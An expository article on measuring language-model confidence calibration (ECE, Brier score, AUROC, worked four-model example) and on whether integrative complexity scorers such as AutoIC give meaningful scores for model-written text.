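# Multi-perspective reasoning and calibration in language models

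## Calibration, discrimination and the ways a model expresses confidence

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often answers given with that confidence are right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. Likewise, about 70% of the answers a language model gives with 70% confidence should be correct. Models often fail this test, mostly by being overconfident. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions and found that average confidence was 88%, while accuracy was 79%.

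One proposed remedy is multi-perspective reasoning, in which a model sets out rival answers or views and weighs them before it concludes. Psychologists score a similar habit in human writing from 1 to 7, on a measure called integrative complexity. Developers can prompt or train a model to reason this way, and they can also train it to give balanced, hedged answers. It is an open question whether any of these methods brings a model's confidence closer to its accuracy or only makes it sound less sure.

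Multi-perspective reasoning could plausibly reduce overconfidence. A person who has thought only of reasons for her answer cannot tell how good the reasons against it are. Once she sees them, she should become less sure, especially where the opposing case is strongest. Michael and colleagues cite psychological findings that people become less overconfident when they reflect on why they might be wrong or what information they lack, and they see a possible parallel in their own data. In one task, models guessed a person's age at death and gave the probability that the guess would land within a set number of years. Stated confidence correlated with the true probability at 0.94 for the five reasoning models, which write out a reasoning trace before the final answer, and at 0.48 for the other six. This is suggestive at most, since the two groups differ in many other ways and a long trace may contain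 no opposing arguments.

Another reason is specific to language models. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) argue that a model tends to accept any claim in its prompt when it has little information about that claim. In their example, a model with no information about a man named Kang Ji-hwan might assign 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, in a separate conversation, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. Neither number looks wrong alone, but the two claims can't both be true, so a total of 120% shows that the model is overconfident. Wang and Stengel-Eskin correct for this by dividing each confidence by the total, which gives 50% here (0.6/1.2). Whether a model achieves anything similar by discussing the alternatives in its own text is a separate question.

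The doubtful step in this argument is from "less sure" to "less sure in the right places". A speaker who adds "but I could be mistaken" to everything is more modest but no more informative. Distinguishing between these two kinds of change requires a second concept and some arithmetic.

### How to score confidence

Discrimination, which forecasters call resolution, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means chance performance and 1 means perfect separation. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, a model can have excellent discrimination even when its confidence percentages are far from its actual accuracy.

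For calibration the usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total number of answers. The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins, and it does not show the direction of the error. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports a signed calibration gap, which is average confidence minus accuracy. The gap is positive for an overconfident model and negative for an underconfident one.

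The Brier score is older and does a different job. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it at the US Weather Bureau for grading weather forecasts. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Lower is better. A model that gives 50% to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens.

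The Brier score is a proper scoring rule. In the definition of Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a rule is proper if a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she really believes, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. The proof for the Brier score takes one line. Suppose she believes the chance is q and reports p. Her expected penalty is

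q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

and only the first term on the right depends on her report. It is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. Plenty of natural-looking alternatives lack this property. If the penalty were the plain distance between p and y, a forecaster who believed 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting it and 0.30 for reporting 100%, so the rule would pay her to exaggerate.

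ECE is not a proper scoring rule either, which matters when developers use it to judge a training method. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated a predictor that gives the average success rate as its confidence for every answer. It got a perfect ECE but an AUROC of 0.5, the same as chance.

A decomposition that Allan Murphy published in 1973 shows how calibration and discrimination both enter the Brier score. Let P_k be one of the distinct confidence values a model uses, n_k the number of answers at that value, f_k the share of those answers that are right, and f the share right overall. Then, as Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, sets it out:

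Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- reliability = Σ (n_k / N) × (f_k − P_k)²
- resolution = Σ (n_k / N) × (f_k − f)²
- uncertainty = f(1 − f)

The name "reliability" is unfortunate, because the term measures an error and should be small. Siegert explains the terms by supposing that each stated confidence is replaced with the success rate of the answers given at that confidence, so that "90%" becomes "70%" if those answers were right 70% of the time. Reliability is the amount by which this replacement improves the Brier score. Resolution is the amount by which the corrected forecasts beat stating the overall accuracy every time. Uncertainty is the Brier score from stating the overall accuracy every time, and it depends only on how many answers are right.

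The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert conclude that a statistician with enough past answers can always correct reliability after the fact, but cannot create resolution that way. So if training a model to consider many views improves only the reliability term, a developer could have achieved the same gain with a small lookup table.

### Four models with the same accuracy

Suppose four models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. They differ only in their stated confidence. Model A gives 90% every time, model B 50% every time and model C 70% every time. Model D gives 90% on 60 questions, 54 of which it gets right, and 40% on the other 40, 16 of which it gets right.

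| Model | Calibration gap | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| B | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.79 |

The uncertainty term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for all four. Model A, which is overconfident, scores 0.01 on each of its 70 right answers and 0.81 on each of its 30 wrong ones, for an average of 0.25. Model B is underconfident and has the same average because it scores 0.25 on every question.

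Model C is perfectly calibrated, but its user knows only that about 30 of the 100 answers are wrong, not which ones. The user of model D can act on the 60 high-confidence answers, six of which are wrong, and check the other 40. C and D have the same ECE but different Brier scores.

A blanket habit of caution might lower every model's confidence by 20 points. Model A would then match model C, and its Brier score would improve from 0.25 to 0.21. Model B would give 30% confidence to answers that are right 70% of the time, and its Brier score would worsen to 0.37. Model D's would worsen from 0.15 to 0.19. In general, if g is the calibration gap and d is the size of the cut, the Brier score changes by d² − 2dg, as long as no confidence reaches zero. The cut improves the score only when d is less than twice the overconfidence, so any cut worsens the score of a model that is already calibrated or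 underconfident. AUROC would not change for any of the four models, because subtracting the same amount from every confidence value preserves their order.

Real models come close to several of these cases. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-sol put nearly all its answers between 90% and 100%. In one condition, 123 such answers had an average confidence of 98.5% and an accuracy of 82.9%, a pattern like model A's but with higher accuracy. By contrast, ffrench-Constant and colleagues found Claude Opus 4.6 underconfident on all four of their question types, though its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well and it tied for the best Brier score among 15 models, at 0.103. Because it was already underconfident, training it to express less confidence would probably have made its scores worse.

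The same model can be overconfident on a hard version of a task and underconfident on an easier one. In the age-at-death task of Michael and colleagues, average confidence was 34.2% against a true probability of 9.6% when the guess had to fall within one year, and 80.5% against 92.0% when it had to fall within twenty. Lowering confidence uniformly would therefore improve calibration on the one-year version but worsen it on the twenty-year version.

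A model can also discriminate usefully even when it is very badly calibrated. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to pick open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of resolving, and to give a probability for each. On the 87 usable problems its average probability was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%). ECE was 0.513. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% throughout and much worse than the roughly 0.09 for answering 10% throughout. Yet AUROC was 0.714, and the model solved the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher at more than three times the rate of the rest. Decomposing the Brier score using the paper's confidence bands gives a reliability of about 0.27 and a resolution of about 0.01. Nearly all of the problem is therefore miscalibration,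 which a lookup table could correct. A mathematician choosing which problems to give the model could use its ranking without recalibration.

A model can also achieve a high AUROC just by recognizing which questions are hard. Xia and colleagues also simulated a predictor whose confidence depends on the question's difficulty and not on the answer, and it scored an AUROC of 0.83 and a near-perfect ECE. Weighing the case against a particular answer should help a model separate right from wrong answers to the same question, but an experiment that pools easy and hard questions may not show whether it does.

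### Three places where confidence appears

So far "confidence" has meant a number that comes with an answer. We can look for it in at least three places in a language model.

Internal confidence is an estimate computed from the model's workings or behaviour. Researchers may take the probability that the model assigned to its answer's tokens (words or pieces of words), train a small classifier (called a probe) on its hidden states, or ask the same question ten times and count how often the answers agree. Verbalized confidence is a probability that the model writes in its answer, such as "70%". Hedges are words and phrases that signal uncertainty, such as "perhaps" or "it may be that".

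Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found little evidence that these three signals measure the same quantity in five small Qwen2.5 models. The raw correlation between verbalized confidence and a probe on hidden states was 0.086. On 842 questions with every signal available, and after recalibration, verbalized confidence had a lower ECE than agreement across samples (0.033 against 0.068), but only half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064) and therefore a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). Its ECE was low because, like model C's confidence, it stayed near the average success rate. A researcher who looked at ECE alone would have picked the less useful signal. These are small models from an older generation, and the exact figures may not carry over to current ones.

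The signals can differ for several reasons. Verbalized confidence is itself generated text, and *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out that a model learns from its training text how people express confidence, not how often they are right when they do. Models also pick up human habits from this text, such as favoring round numbers. The non-reasoning models that Michael and colleagues tested gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their reports on the age-at-death task. RLHF, which trains a model toward answers that people prefer, may also make models sound more confident if people prefer assured answers.

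A model's stated confidence also depends on how one asks for it. Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels, and as a choice between answering and passing, where a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two. No two formats correlated above 0.25. Under that scoring, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds, yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated at least 90% confidence. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, also found that models assign up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user.

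Internal confidence also has defects. A token probability need not be the probability that the answer is correct, as *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) points out, so evaluating it with ECE can mislead even when it ranks answers well. Reasoning traces make this problem worse. Michael and colleagues observe that once a trace contains the words "the answer should be C", the probability of the token "C" in the final answer reflects that sentence more than any remaining doubt. The final token's probability is therefore a poor measure of uncertainty for a model that argues several sides before choosing one. Measuring agreement across repeated samples avoids this particular problem but takes roughly ten times as much compute.

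Hedges are the least precise of these signals. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. People also hedge for reasons unrelated to probability, such as to be polite, to defer to a superior, or to limit the blame if they turn out wrong. A model that imitates human prose may reproduce hedges without the uncertainty they sometimes express. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that two Llama 3.1 models were about equally accurate whether their wording was strong, moderate or weak, so adjusting trust to the wording would not have helped a reader.

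Hedges are also hard to score. Michael and colleagues dropped 54 responses in which models wrote "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because they had not set a rule in advance for scoring them. On four-choice questions, ffrench-Constant and colleagues count a refusal or an unusable reply as a random guess at 25% confidence. They argue that leaving such replies out would make the models that refuse most often on difficult questions look better than they are. Training toward balanced answers could well produce more of these replies, and the scoring rule would then affect the result.

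### Questions of fact and questions of value

Every formula above contains y, the outcome. If nothing makes an answer right or wrong, there is no y and calibration has no meaning. Wang and Stengel-Eskin's definition covers only claims with a truth value of 0 or 1. Khaitan and colleagues removed three conjectures from their list because the entries turned out not to state a clear true-or-false question.

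"Did this law reduce road deaths?" has an answer, even if the evidence is poor and economists disagree. So does a forecast, once the date has passed. "Should the state restrict people's freedom in order to reduce road deaths?" is a question about how to weigh freedom against safety, and nobody could check a model's reply of "70% yes". Some philosophers hold that moral questions have true answers, but calibration on them still can't be measured without an agreed answer key.

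Balance on the second sort of question can still be good, because a reader may want the main positions and the reasons for them without pressure toward one. This is a kind of fairness, and one can assess it by asking, for example, whether people on each side recognise their own view in the answer. It is not evidence of calibration, and it can do harm when the habit spreads to factual questions. A model that gives two sides equal room on a question the evidence has settled is behaving like model B, attaching something like 50% to an answer it could have given with confidence. Many real questions mix the two kinds, and then it makes sense to state confidence on the factual parts and lay out the disagreement on the rest.

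### What multi-perspective training could change

On factual questions, training a model to weigh several perspectives could have three different effects on its confidence.

Multi-perspective reasoning could make confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The model would find strong objections mostly where its answer was wrong, and would lower its confidence there while keeping or raising it elsewhere. Resolution and AUROC would rise, as in a move from model C to model D. This is the improvement expected under the overconfidence account. A lower Brier score alone cannot show that discrimination has improved, because the score also falls when a model simply gets more answers right. A rise in accuracy from 70% to 90% cuts the uncertainty term from 0.21 to 0.09 even if discrimination does not change.

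Training could instead lower confidence equally on all answers. AUROC would then stay flat, while ECE and the Brier score could improve or worsen, depending on the model's initial calibration. A better ECE is therefore weak evidence of anything beyond a general shift in confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained a model with a reward that explicitly penalised the squared error of its stated confidence. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise.

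Training could also change only the wording. The model would write "perhaps" and "on the other hand" more often, but the probabilities it gives when asked, the consistency of its answers across repeated samples and its accuracy would stay the same. Both this result and the uniform cut are forms of surface diffidence, meaning hedging or low confidence that does not depend on whether the answer is likely to be right. A study that only counts hedges, or only asks readers how humble a model sounds, cannot distinguish either from a gain in discrimination.

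## How integrative complexity is scored, and whether it can be scored in model outputs

Integrative complexity measures whether a text recognises more than one legitimate perspective and explains how they are related. This is more demanding than counting hedges, and it seems like a natural way to check whether training has taught a model to reason from several perspectives. Trained people can score human writing for it with good agreement, and computer programs can score it less well. We don't know whether the scores are meaningful for text written by a language model, and there are good reasons to doubt that they are.

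### From a personality trait to a property of texts

The measure began as a personality test. Suedfeld, Tetlock and Streufert (1992), in *Conceptual/integrative complexity*, trace the idea of "conceptual complexity" to George Kelly's personal construct theory of 1955. In a 1961 version, people developed through four stages, each fostered by a different way of raising children. In 1967 the psychologists Schroder, Driver and Streufert replaced the stages with a continuum and described conceptual complexity as a fairly stable trait. Some people judge the world along one dimension, while others use several and connect them.

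To measure the trait, researchers gave people sentence openings, such as "When I am criticized" or "Rules", and a minute or two to write a paragraph from each. But in most studies the majority of scores fell between 1 and 2 on the seven-point scale, which made it hard to tell people apart.

In 1976 Suedfeld and Rank applied the scale to the letters and public statements of revolutionary leaders, which had not been written for psychological research. This made it possible to score almost any connected text. Scores for the same person turned out to vary widely. *Assessing integrative complexity at a distance* (Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock, 2003) reports that Robert E. Lee's score fell from 4.60 at Antietam to 1.50 at Spotsylvania as the Confederacy weakened, then recovered once he had decided to surrender. Suedfeld and Tetlock found in 1977 that leaders' complexity dropped before the First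 World War and the Korean War, but held steady or rose in crises that ended peacefully, such as the Cuban Missile Crisis. Researchers came to study this changeable quality, the complexity a person shows in a particular text at a particular time, and called it "integrative complexity".

Integrative complexity measures the structure of thought, not its content, so a high score doesn't imply a correct conclusion. Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock stress this. For example, Neville Chamberlain's policy of balancing deterrence with reassurance was integratively complex, and Churchill's demand to end it was simple. Whether complex reasoners are more accurate on average is a separate, empirical question.

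Complexity also tends to be highest when two values that a person considers important conflict. Students who care about both protecting the environment and growing the economy write more complex essays about that conflict than about two values they see as compatible. Much of the evidence about what raises complexity therefore comes from questions of value, which have no agreed correct answers, and it may not apply to questions of fact.

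### What the scores mean

Differentiation means recognizing distinct perspectives on an issue, or distinct dimensions of it, and treating at least two as legitimate. Integration, which requires differentiation, means explaining how these perspectives or dimensions are related, for example through a trade-off, a synthesis or a wider principle that covers them.

*The conceptual/integrative complexity scoring manual* (1992) assigns a 1 to a text with neither differentiation nor integration and a 3 to a text with differentiation alone. A 5 requires explicit connections between the perspectives, and a 7 requires a general principle that explains how they interact. Scores of 2, 4 and 6 are for texts that only imply what the next level would state. Here are four invented answers to the question "Did the city's lower speed limit reduce road deaths?"

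| Score | Sample answer | Reason for the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Yes. The lower limit saved lives, and everyone who has seen the figures agrees." | One view, without qualification |
| 3 | "Deaths fell after the city lowered the limit. On the other hand, they also fell in cities that changed nothing." | Two considerations, left unconnected |
| 5 | "Deaths fell here and in cities that kept the old limit. Safer cars probably explain the fall that all the cities share. The lower limit explains the extra fall among pedestrians, whom a safer car protects less." | An explicit account of how the two considerations fit together |
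| 7 | "A crash kills when its force exceeds what the person hit can survive. Safer cars shield their passengers, and lower limits reduce the force on everyone. Each measure therefore matters less where the other has already removed most of the danger, so the limit did more for pedestrians than for drivers and would do little in a city where few people walk." | A general principle that covers both causes, their interaction and the limits of the conclusion |

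Hedging alone gets a low score on this scale, so human coders who follow the scoring rules are not just measuring diffidence. The University of British Columbia's *Complexity Scoring Guidelines*, which explain the official scores for a set of practice paragraphs, describe one paragraph as the epitome of a 2 because it is full of phrases like "I guess" and "it just depends". Another gets a 2 for calling its own information "pure conjecture". But a paragraph that ends in a "firm belief" gets a 5, because the writer draws on a loving childhood in the Great Depression and on later work as a nurse to explain why she thinks money does not bring happiness.

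On factual questions with a settled answer, though, a higher score can go with worse calibration. A paragraph in the practice set gets a 1 because it dismisses every view but its own, and coders also ignore a "straw man" that the writer raises only to refute. If a model considers a rival answer, finds decisive evidence against it and rejects it, it has reasoned well and should be confident, but its text could well score a 1. A model that treated the refuted answer as still plausible would be more likely to get a 3.

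### Dialectical and elaborative complexity

A text can also score high without considering the other side, by developing a single view in several connected ways. In 2008, Conway and colleagues called this elaborative complexity and distinguished it from dialectical complexity, which comes from competing views that the writer takes seriously.

The following answer would score 5, although it gives no reason to doubt that a lower speed limit worked: "The lower limit saved lives in two ways. Drivers had more time to stop, so there were fewer collisions, and the remaining collisions were less violent. The two effects multiply, because a driver who brakes earlier also hits more slowly." It earns the 5 by differentiating two mechanisms and explicitly connecting them. The practice paragraphs include a similar real case, in which a speaker argues that a resolution should not be voted against because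 it is moderate, reasonably worded and mindful of past provocations. The official score is 4, although every point favours the same conclusion.

Only dialectical complexity fits the argument that multi-perspective reasoning reduces overconfidence, because that argument depends on the reasoner considering the case against her answer. Elaborative complexity might well have the opposite effect, since a person who has worked out three connected reasons for her view has more grounds to feel sure of it. A study that reports only the overall score mixes the two types. In *Integrative Complexity Coding Raises Integratively Complex Issues*, Tetlock, Metz and colleagues (2014) call for sharper definitions of both types before researchers build better automated scorers.

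### How people learn to score, and how well they agree

Coders score passages that each develop one idea, usually a paragraph. For each person and occasion, they score at least five randomly chosen passages and average the scores. They skip quotations, proverbs and ironic remarks.

The University of British Columbia's *Integrative Complexity Training READ ME!* (2005) describes how people learn to score integrative complexity. A learner reads an introductory chapter and the manual, scores sets of practice paragraphs one at a time while checking the answers, and then takes a test alone. To qualify, she needs a reliability of at least 0.85 with an expert's scores. Live workshops last up to two weeks. In research, coders must also reach 0.85 with other independent scorers of the same material.

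A correlation of 0.85 is good, but it doesn't mean the scores match, since a coder who always scored one point above the expert would have a perfect correlation. Experts also disagree about some practice paragraphs. One has the official score "4 or 5", and another was a 3 for years until participants in a May 2000 workshop decided that its last sentence hinted at an overall scheme, which would make it a 4. According to the guidelines, scoring depends largely on the coder's interpretation, and coders should not read too much into the text.

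Even so, the method works outside the laboratory where it began. Dobbrick, Jakob and colleagues, in *Enhancing Theory-Informed Dictionary Approaches with "Glass-box" Machine Learning*, had three trained coders score online comments about religion in English and German. In pretests, their agreement was between 0.85 and 0.88 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The main obstacle is that scoring by hand takes too much work to cover the millions of answers that a training run produces.

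### AutoIC, a program that scores by vocabulary

The best-known automated scorer is AutoIC, which Conway, Conway and colleagues (2014), in *Automated Integrative Complexity*, introduced as a faster substitute for human coders. Expert coders went through words and phrases that might signal complexity or its absence, used synonym trees to widen the lists, adjusted the system on hand-scored text and then tested it on new text. Conway, Conway and Houck (2020), in *Validating Automated Integrative Complexity*, describe how the program works:

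1. It divides a document into paragraphs of equal size and gives each a base score of 1.
2. It searches each paragraph for more than 3,500 root words and phrases. Many roots match several forms, so "complex" also catches "complexity".
3. Each root belongs to one of 13 lists, and each list carries its own number of points, depending on how likely its words are to indicate complexity. "On the other hand" is worth two points, which takes a paragraph from 1 to 3.
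4. Differentiation words cannot raise a paragraph above 3, however many there are. A higher score requires words from the integration lists, such as "proportional to" or "integrated with".
5. The document's score is the average over its paragraphs.

The cap at 3 follows the human scale, on which a long series of unconnected perspectives still earns only a 3. The program can't copy the coder's judgment about whether a phrase signals differentiation. The scoring manual lists "on the other hand" as a "content flag", a phrase that alerts the coder to look for differentiation, but it warns that such flags are neither necessary nor sufficient for a score.

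Across nine sets of human-written text, AutoIC's scores correlated with those of expert coders at 0.46 by paragraph and 0.82 by document. On text that the developers had not used to build the system, the paragraph correlation was 0.41. Later studies of religious documents, fictional characters and decision-making exercises found correlations between 0.46 and 0.53. A correlation of 0.46 means the program's scores account for about a fifth of the variation in the human scores (0.46² = 0.21), far too little to trust the score of any single paragraph. Averages are more reliable because many of the program's overestimates and underestimates cancel out.

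AutoIC reached an alpha of 0.72 on the standard coding test. *Finding uncommon ground*, a study that used the program on extremist forum posts, describes this as just below the 0.85 of human scorers. That understates the gap if 0.85 is a correlation, as Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock describe it. By the usual formula for two scorers, an alpha of 0.72 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.56.

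AutoIC is still much better than general-purpose word counts. Some researchers have used the "analytic thinking" score from Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that counts words in psychological categories, to measure integrative complexity. That score correlates with expert scores of integrative complexity at only 0.14.

Conway, Conway and Houck also checked whether AutoIC reproduces expected differences. Fourteen classic works of philosophy averaged 2.60, US presidents' State of the Union speeches 2.10 and laypeople's short essays about their beliefs 1.96. In all 153 comparisons between a passage of philosophy and a passage from Donald Trump's 2016 debates, the philosophy scored higher. This is encouraging but not a very demanding test, since almost any measure of vocabulary should separate philosophy from a televised debate.

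AutoIC had mixed results on a harder test, which was to repeat older hand-scored studies. Hand scoring had shown lower complexity in the counselling sessions of smokers who went on to quit. AutoIC found the same, with an almost identical difference when it scored the same paragraphs (0.77 standard deviations against 0.74). It also confirmed that the complexity of State of the Union speeches falls over a president's first term, but the effect was about a fifth of the original size. It did not reproduce a reported link between this decline and re-election. The developers suggest that human coders may have caught a nuance that the program missed, or that the original finding was wrong.

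### Other automated scorers

Robertson, Aiello and Quercia (2019), in *The Language of Dialogue Is Complex*, objected that AutoIC measures what people say, while integrative complexity is about how they say it. They trained a classifier on 639 hand-scored texts, using vocabulary and grammatical features such as the share of adjectives and adverbs. The classifier scored 16 paragraphs correctly on the official 30-paragraph coding test, only slightly more than the 13 AutoIC scored correctly with its decimals rounded down. It never predicted a score above 4, so it missed all five paragraphs whose correct score was 5, 6 or 7. Conway, Conway and Houck later found that the classifier gave exactly 3 to every philosophical work in their comparison with Trump, and ranked the philosophy higher in only a third of the trials. Neither program reliably recognises integration, the part of the scale that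 requires the most complex reasoning.

A scorer that works on one kind of text may fail on another. Dobbrick and colleagues took a formula that other researchers had built from LIWC categories for debates in the Swiss parliament and applied it to 4,800 online comments. Its scores were almost uncorrelated with human scores (−0.07 in English and 0.01 in German). The formula adds points for long words and for tentative words like "maybe" and "perhaps", and it subtracts points for a category that includes "but" and "without". When Dobbrick and colleagues fitted the weights to the hand-scored English comments by linear regression, the category with "but" received the largest positive weight. More flexible methods using the same ten categories raised the correlation to nearly 0.7.

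This sort of formula would be especially misleading for language models. If a developer trained a model to write "perhaps" more often, its score would rise, and she might report a gain in complexity when the model only sounded more tentative.

Language models are now also used to score integrative complexity, and they look like the best automated option for human writing. *Automated scoring of adult ego development from sentence completions* describes a "language complexity" indicator produced by evolutionary prompt optimization, an automated search for the instructions that work best. On text held out from training, its predictions agreed with human integrative complexity scores at an intraclass correlation (ICC, where 1 is perfect agreement) of 0.771 for the University of British Columbia's reference set and 0.727 for online comments.

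Researchers have also had some success using models to score related qualities. *Shadows of wisdom* (Stavropoulos, Crone and Grossmann, 2024) compared GPT-4 and other models with expert coders in scoring 347 adults' accounts of a conflict at work for open-mindedness, intellectual humility, perspective-taking and the search for compromise. A model that labels shifts of perspective in reasoning traces has agreed with a human rater at an ICC of 0.756. These qualities overlap with integrative complexity but are not the same, because a person can be humble about a single simple view, and a trace can change perspective repeatedly without connecting the perspectives.

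The value of such results depends on how the researchers obtained them. *Validating the use of large language models for psychological text classification* (2025) describes a sensible procedure. The researchers hand-coded 1,500 texts for each of three tasks, refined their instructions to GPT-4o on a third of the texts, and tested the final instructions on the rest. They also read the model's mistakes to see which parts of the concept it missed. They note that human coders can agree closely and still be wrong if they share a misconception about what they are coding.

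### A stock answer always earns a 3

All of the agreement figures above come from text that people wrote. AutoIC's rules show how easily they could fail to carry over to models. Consider three short answers:

- "Deaths fell after the city lowered the limit. On the other hand, they also fell in cities that changed nothing."
- "On the one hand, Canberra is the capital of Australia. On the other hand, some people may feel differently."
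- "On the one hand, seven is a prime number. On the other hand, the soup is cold."

Each answer starts at 1 and gains two points for "on the other hand". The cap stops other differentiation words from adding more. If none of the answers contains a word from the integration lists, all three score 3, which is higher than the average for the fourteen works of philosophy. A trained coder would also give the speed limit answer a 3, but she would see that the answer about Canberra has no real second side and that the last answer has no subject.

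The score of 3 applies only to the paragraph that contains the phrase. If a model writes four paragraphs, uses the phrase in one and has no listed words in the others, the document averages (3 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.5. But a model that puts a contrast in every paragraph scores 3 overall, and training could easily instil that habit. If the model answers every question this way, every answer gets the same complexity score, so the score can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

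The program is reasonably designed for its original purpose. Conway, Conway and Houck justify the two points on the grounds that "on the other hand" rarely appears without indicating differentiation. This is a claim about how often human writers use the phrase sincerely. It no longer applies if a language model has learned to produce the phrase because raters or instructions favour balanced answers. The high agreement by document is at risk for the same reason. Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, but a model that repeats one empty formula produces the same error in every paragraph, which averaging can't remove.

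### Why better scorers could still be misled

A scorer that understands sentences would not fall for the cold soup. Several other problems would remain.

Text length can confound the scores. Human scores tend to rise with the number of words, partly because it takes space to set out two views and connect them. When asked for more complexity, language models seem to mostly add length. *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026) tested models on giving answers at five increasing levels of complexity. The models lengthened their answers fairly reliably, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so at every step for 98.98% of the inputs, but the amount of jargon and information often fell when it should have risen. Length, jargon and information are not measures of integrative complexity, but the results suggest that a training method that only lengthens answers could be mistaken for one that deepens them.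 Robertson and colleagues and Dobbrick and colleagues both took steps to keep text length from affecting their scorers. AutoIC's division of text into equal-size paragraphs also helps, but only with documents long enough to divide.

Learned templates are harder to deal with. *A Matter of Perspective(s)* (2025) compared human and model responses to scenarios of subtle sexism and found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 combined more perspectives than either the human participants or the older GPT-3. The newer models may have considered the scenarios more fully, or they may have learned that a good answer to a sensitive question lists several viewpoints. Counting perspectives cannot distinguish between these explanations. The coding guidelines tell human scorers to ignore clichés, but scorers must first recognise them. A paragraph may look thoughtful by itself but turn out to be formulaic when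 a scorer sees the same three considerations in the same order in answers to fifty different questions. Tetlock and colleagues had already asked for clearer rules on how much context coders should consider, and the need is more pressing for model text.

Public wording can also differ from the process that produced it. Researchers on human complexity have debated this problem for decades under the name of impression management. A politician's statements may be complex because she thinks that way, or because she wants to appear to have considered every point of view before choosing a policy. Researchers tested this by comparing leaders' public statements with their private papers. Two studies found the difference that impression management predicts, and three did not. Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock conclude that integrative complexity reflects both thought and social influence tactics.

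With a language model, one might try the same comparison between the reasoning trace and the final answer. If the answer presents two sides but the trace went straight to a conclusion, the balance was probably added for the reader. A model can also weigh four possibilities in its trace and then state one of them flatly. Scoring only the final answer would miss these differences. But the trace can't be treated as a private diary, because it is also generated text shaped by training, and it may leave out what actually determined the answer. Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock note that even people writing diaries have future readers in mind, and concede that at this point the impression management hypothesis becomes impossible to refute.

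A complexity score can be useful for prediction even if it is unclear whether it reflects how someone thinks. Falling complexity in leaders' speeches can warn of war whether the leaders are thinking more simply or only trying to look resolute. A score for a model's outputs could likewise be useful if it predicted the model's mistakes, whatever the reason for the wording. Researchers would have to show this for models directly. Human scores get much of their meaning from evidence that complexity falls with fatigue, time pressure and danger, and there is no comparable body of findings for language models.

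A language model used as a scorer may share the style of the model that wrote the text. A small medical pilot, *Conceptual proposal for LLM-generated FDG PET/CT follow-up reports in melanoma*, had GPT-4o and Claude rate the quality of scan reports written by people and by the two models. Both gave every model-written report a perfect mean score of 1.000. Claude scored the human reports for two of the three cases lower, at 0.944 and 0.917. One group of human readers gave Claude's reports between 0.694 and 0.833. The pilot covered only three cases and assessed a different quality, so it only hints at what might happen with integrative complexity. The risk is still plausible, because a model trained to prefer balanced prose might also give such prose higher scores.

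Using several models as scorers does not remove the problem, because models that learned from similar text could easily agree on the same mistakes. Their agreement can't replace a comparison with trained people. In *Automated Generation of Complexity-Validated Decision Scenarios Using Large Language Models* (2026), five model families agreed almost perfectly (ICC of 0.997) on the complexity of model-generated scenarios, though complexity there meant how demanding a decision is rather than integrative complexity.

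### What a sufficient validation would look like

No published study appears to have scored language models' answers for integrative complexity and validated the scores against trained human coders. Until one does, a reported rise in a model's complexity score after training is evidence of little more than a change in its wording. Such a study would be laborious but not especially difficult.

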